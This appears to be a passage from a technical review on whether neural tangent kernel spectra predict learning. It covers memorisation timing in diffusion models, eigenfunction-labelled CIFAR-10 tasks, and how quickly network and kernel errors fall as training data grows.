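Diffusion models allow a regression test whose targets are defined independently of the kernel. These models generate an image by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it. To train one, researchers add noise to real images and have the network predict that noise, or a closely related quantity, under squared loss. A network that fits this training data perfectly can only reproduce its training images. In practice, diffusion models first learn to generate new images and start copying the training set only much later.

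*First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) traced this delay to the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix on the noisy training inputs. Each image appears many times with different noise. Two noisy copies of the same image are similar inputs with different labels, much like the pair labelled 1 and −1 in the two-input example. The network has to learn along directions with small eigenvalues to fit the difference between their labels.

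For lazy networks with high-dimensional inputs, Urfin and colleagues derived two groups of eigenvalues. The larger ones belong to general features of the images and grow in proportion to the number of images, n. The smaller ones belong to the noise that distinguishes copies of the same image and do not depend on n. Because the loss averages over the examples, the time to learn a direction is proportional to n divided by its eigenvalue. The time to learn general features therefore does not depend on n, while the time to memorise the images, and so the time before copying starts, should grow in proportion to n.

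Urfin and colleagues tested this on small greyscale photographs of faces, using the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network and between 256 and 3,072 images (n), with eight noisy copies of each. They kept only the top eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, which has a similar effect to stopping training early. Image quality improved at roughly the same number of eigenvectors for every n, while the model began copying training images at a number proportional to n. With 3,072 images, the model generated new faces over a wide range of eigenvector counts. Contrary to one prediction, the group of large eigenvalues had n members instead of one per pixel, which they attribute to the very unequal variances of natural images.

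They then trained a U-Net, a convolutional network common in diffusion models, on 256 faces in the feature-learning regime. Its kernel changed during training, but the gap between the two groups stayed near the 256th eigenvalue, even while the share of generated images that were copies rose from 0 to 86%. In another run, they added a penalty on the weights and set its strength to the 256th eigenvalue to suppress the directions below the gap. The model then produced no copies in 10,000 training steps, whereas about half of its output was copies without the penalty. Its test loss was no worse with the penalty.

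The gap in the initial spectrum persisted through feature learning, and the penalty experiment supports its link to memorisation. These results only partly test predictions from K₀, because Urfin and colleagues updated the penalty's strength as the kernel changed and did not compare the U-Net's learning times or test error with values computed from its initial kernel. The U-Net experiment also used only one small set of images.

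### Ranking classification tasks

For each task, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues labelled CIFAR-10 images by the sign of one eigenfunction of a network's initial kernel, and only the labels changed between tasks. They trained a fully connected network, LeNet and ResNet18, along with the linear approximation of each, for 100 epochs with a logistic loss.

As the kernel predicts, both the networks and their linear approximations were less accurate on eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues, and ResNet18's weights moved further to fit them. But the networks were much less accurate than their linear approximations, so the initial kernel ranked the tasks correctly but overestimated the networks' accuracy. Kernel predictions usually fail in the opposite direction, with the network doing better than its kernel.

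Two details limit what the ranking shows. First, the sign of an eigenfunction mixes that mode with others. If the eigenfunction's values follow a normal distribution, 2/π, or about 64%, of the sign's power is in the original mode. The tasks therefore differ less in alignment than in eigenvalue. Second, each architecture has its own eigenfunctions, so the 100th task for LeNet is not the 100th task for ResNet18, and the experiment cannot rank networks on a given task.

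### Targets built from the tested kernel

Most of these tests use targets that are exactly or approximately single eigenfunctions of the kernel being tested. This makes the predicted order of the tasks clear in advance, but it also makes the test easier to pass.

For a target that is a single eigenfunction i with power 1, the alignment A(f) is λᵢ and the squared kernel norm is 1/λᵢ. The cumulative power curve is zero before mode i and one from there on, so all the scores rank these targets in the same order. Conflicts like the one between P and Q can arise only when a target mixes eigenfunctions with different eigenvalues. Real tasks nearly always mix many, so experiments on single eigenfunctions cannot show which score best predicts learning on them.

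Some eigenfunctions are far harder to learn than others. In the experiments of Karkada and colleagues, and in those on CIFAR-10, the interesting comparisons are between targets whose eigenvalues are far apart. Two natural ways of labelling the same photographs may differ much less in alignment, so an alignment score could rank eigenfunctions perfectly by difficulty and still be of little use for choosing between real tasks.

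Results on targets built from the kernel are hard to generalise, because whether the network or the kernel is more accurate depends on which family of targets the researchers chose. Such targets do not always favour the kernel. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also used the initial kernel to choose the directions for their flat-boundary tasks, and the convolutional networks were more accurate than their linear approximations on those tasks.

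Simon and colleagues' image experiments avoid the problem because their labels are ordinary classes. However, each pair of classes has its own images, so the eigenvalues change along with the coefficients. The experiments therefore test the error formula as a whole rather than the effect of alignment alone.

### Networks that improve faster with data

On real labels, the accuracy gap between a network and its kernel depends on the amount of training data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with the ten original classes grouped into two sets of five. The networks and their linear approximations had similar accuracy on small training sets. On larger ones, some of the networks were much more accurate than their approximations, and their weights moved further from their initial values. A network can more easily fit a small training set without moving its weights far,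 so the linear approximation stays accurate for longer.

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured how fast the gap between a trained network and kernel regression grows with the number of training images, n. They trained a small convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, and compared it with two kernel regressions, one using the network's own initial kernel and the other using the infinite-width kernel. For each method, they fitted a power law, n^(−β), to the share of test images misclassified, so a larger β means the error falls faster with more data.

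To make the comparison fair to the kernel, all three models used the NTK parametrisation, squared loss and the same optimiser and settings, so that they would become identical at infinite width. Each also stopped training at its lowest test error.

| Model | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own initial kernel | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
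| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

No constant correction factor could repair the kernel's predictions, because the ratio between its error and the network's keeps growing with n.

The result held when the settings changed. Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. Tripling the learning rate gave 0.333, and dividing it by ten gave 0.262. Using all the data at every step gave 0.294, and removing momentum gave 0.310. Training to the end instead of stopping early gave 0.292, compared with 0.219 for the infinite-width kernel under the same condition.

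Since the three models coincide at infinite width, a wide enough network must lose its advantage. With 4,000 training images, Vyas and colleagues saw accuracy first improve with width and then start to decline towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The decline was clearer on a second task, telling odd from even house numbers with 1,000 images, where they could train networks up to 64 times as wide as their standard one. They point out that the kernel limit requires the width to be much larger than the number of examples, but in practice the width is nearly always much smaller.

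They also tested whether a kernel that has already adapted would predict the learning curve. Regression on n examples, using the final kernel of a network trained on n examples, had nearly the same error as the network itself. But when they fixed the kernel after training on 16,000 or 64,000 examples, the learning-curve exponents were only 0.103 and 0.097. Training on more data gave a better kernel, but no fixed kernel improved with further data as fast as the network did. To predict the network's learning curve, one would need to know how its kernel changes at each n.

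The initial kernel described the start of training. With 64,000 examples, the network and its linear approximation behaved almost identically for about 140 batches, or half an epoch. Their behaviour then diverged, and the kernel kept improving at a steady rate on a logarithmic scale until the network had nearly fitted the training data. This is consistent with Bowman and Montúfar's theorem, which guarantees kernel-like behaviour only up to a stopping time.

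These experiments used natural labels, so they test error predictions more realistically than experiments on eigenfunctions do. However, they measured classification error, while the formula predicts squared error. Each experiment also used only one set of labels, so the results do not show whether the initial kernel would rank different tasks correctly. Vyas and colleagues do not claim that the mismatch occurs for every dataset and architecture. Ganguli and Constantinescu found a contrast between sparse parities and smooth targets, which suggests that the size of the mismatch depends strongly on the target.

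Kernel regression often predicts the general pattern of a network's behaviour even when its numerical predictions are wrong. Simon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of data and found that the error curves overlapped early in training and then separated, with the curves for the smallest training sets levelling off first. Kernel regression on MNIST showed the same pattern, with the curves separating at the predicted times, although the images, network and loss differed.

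*Spectral Reach* (2026) notes that the scaling curves of deep networks, which show how error falls with more data, resemble those that kernel models predict. Vyas and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since error followed a power law in both their networks and their kernels, though with different exponents. *Spectral Reach* states that it is still an open question how to include feature learning in the explanation of these curves.
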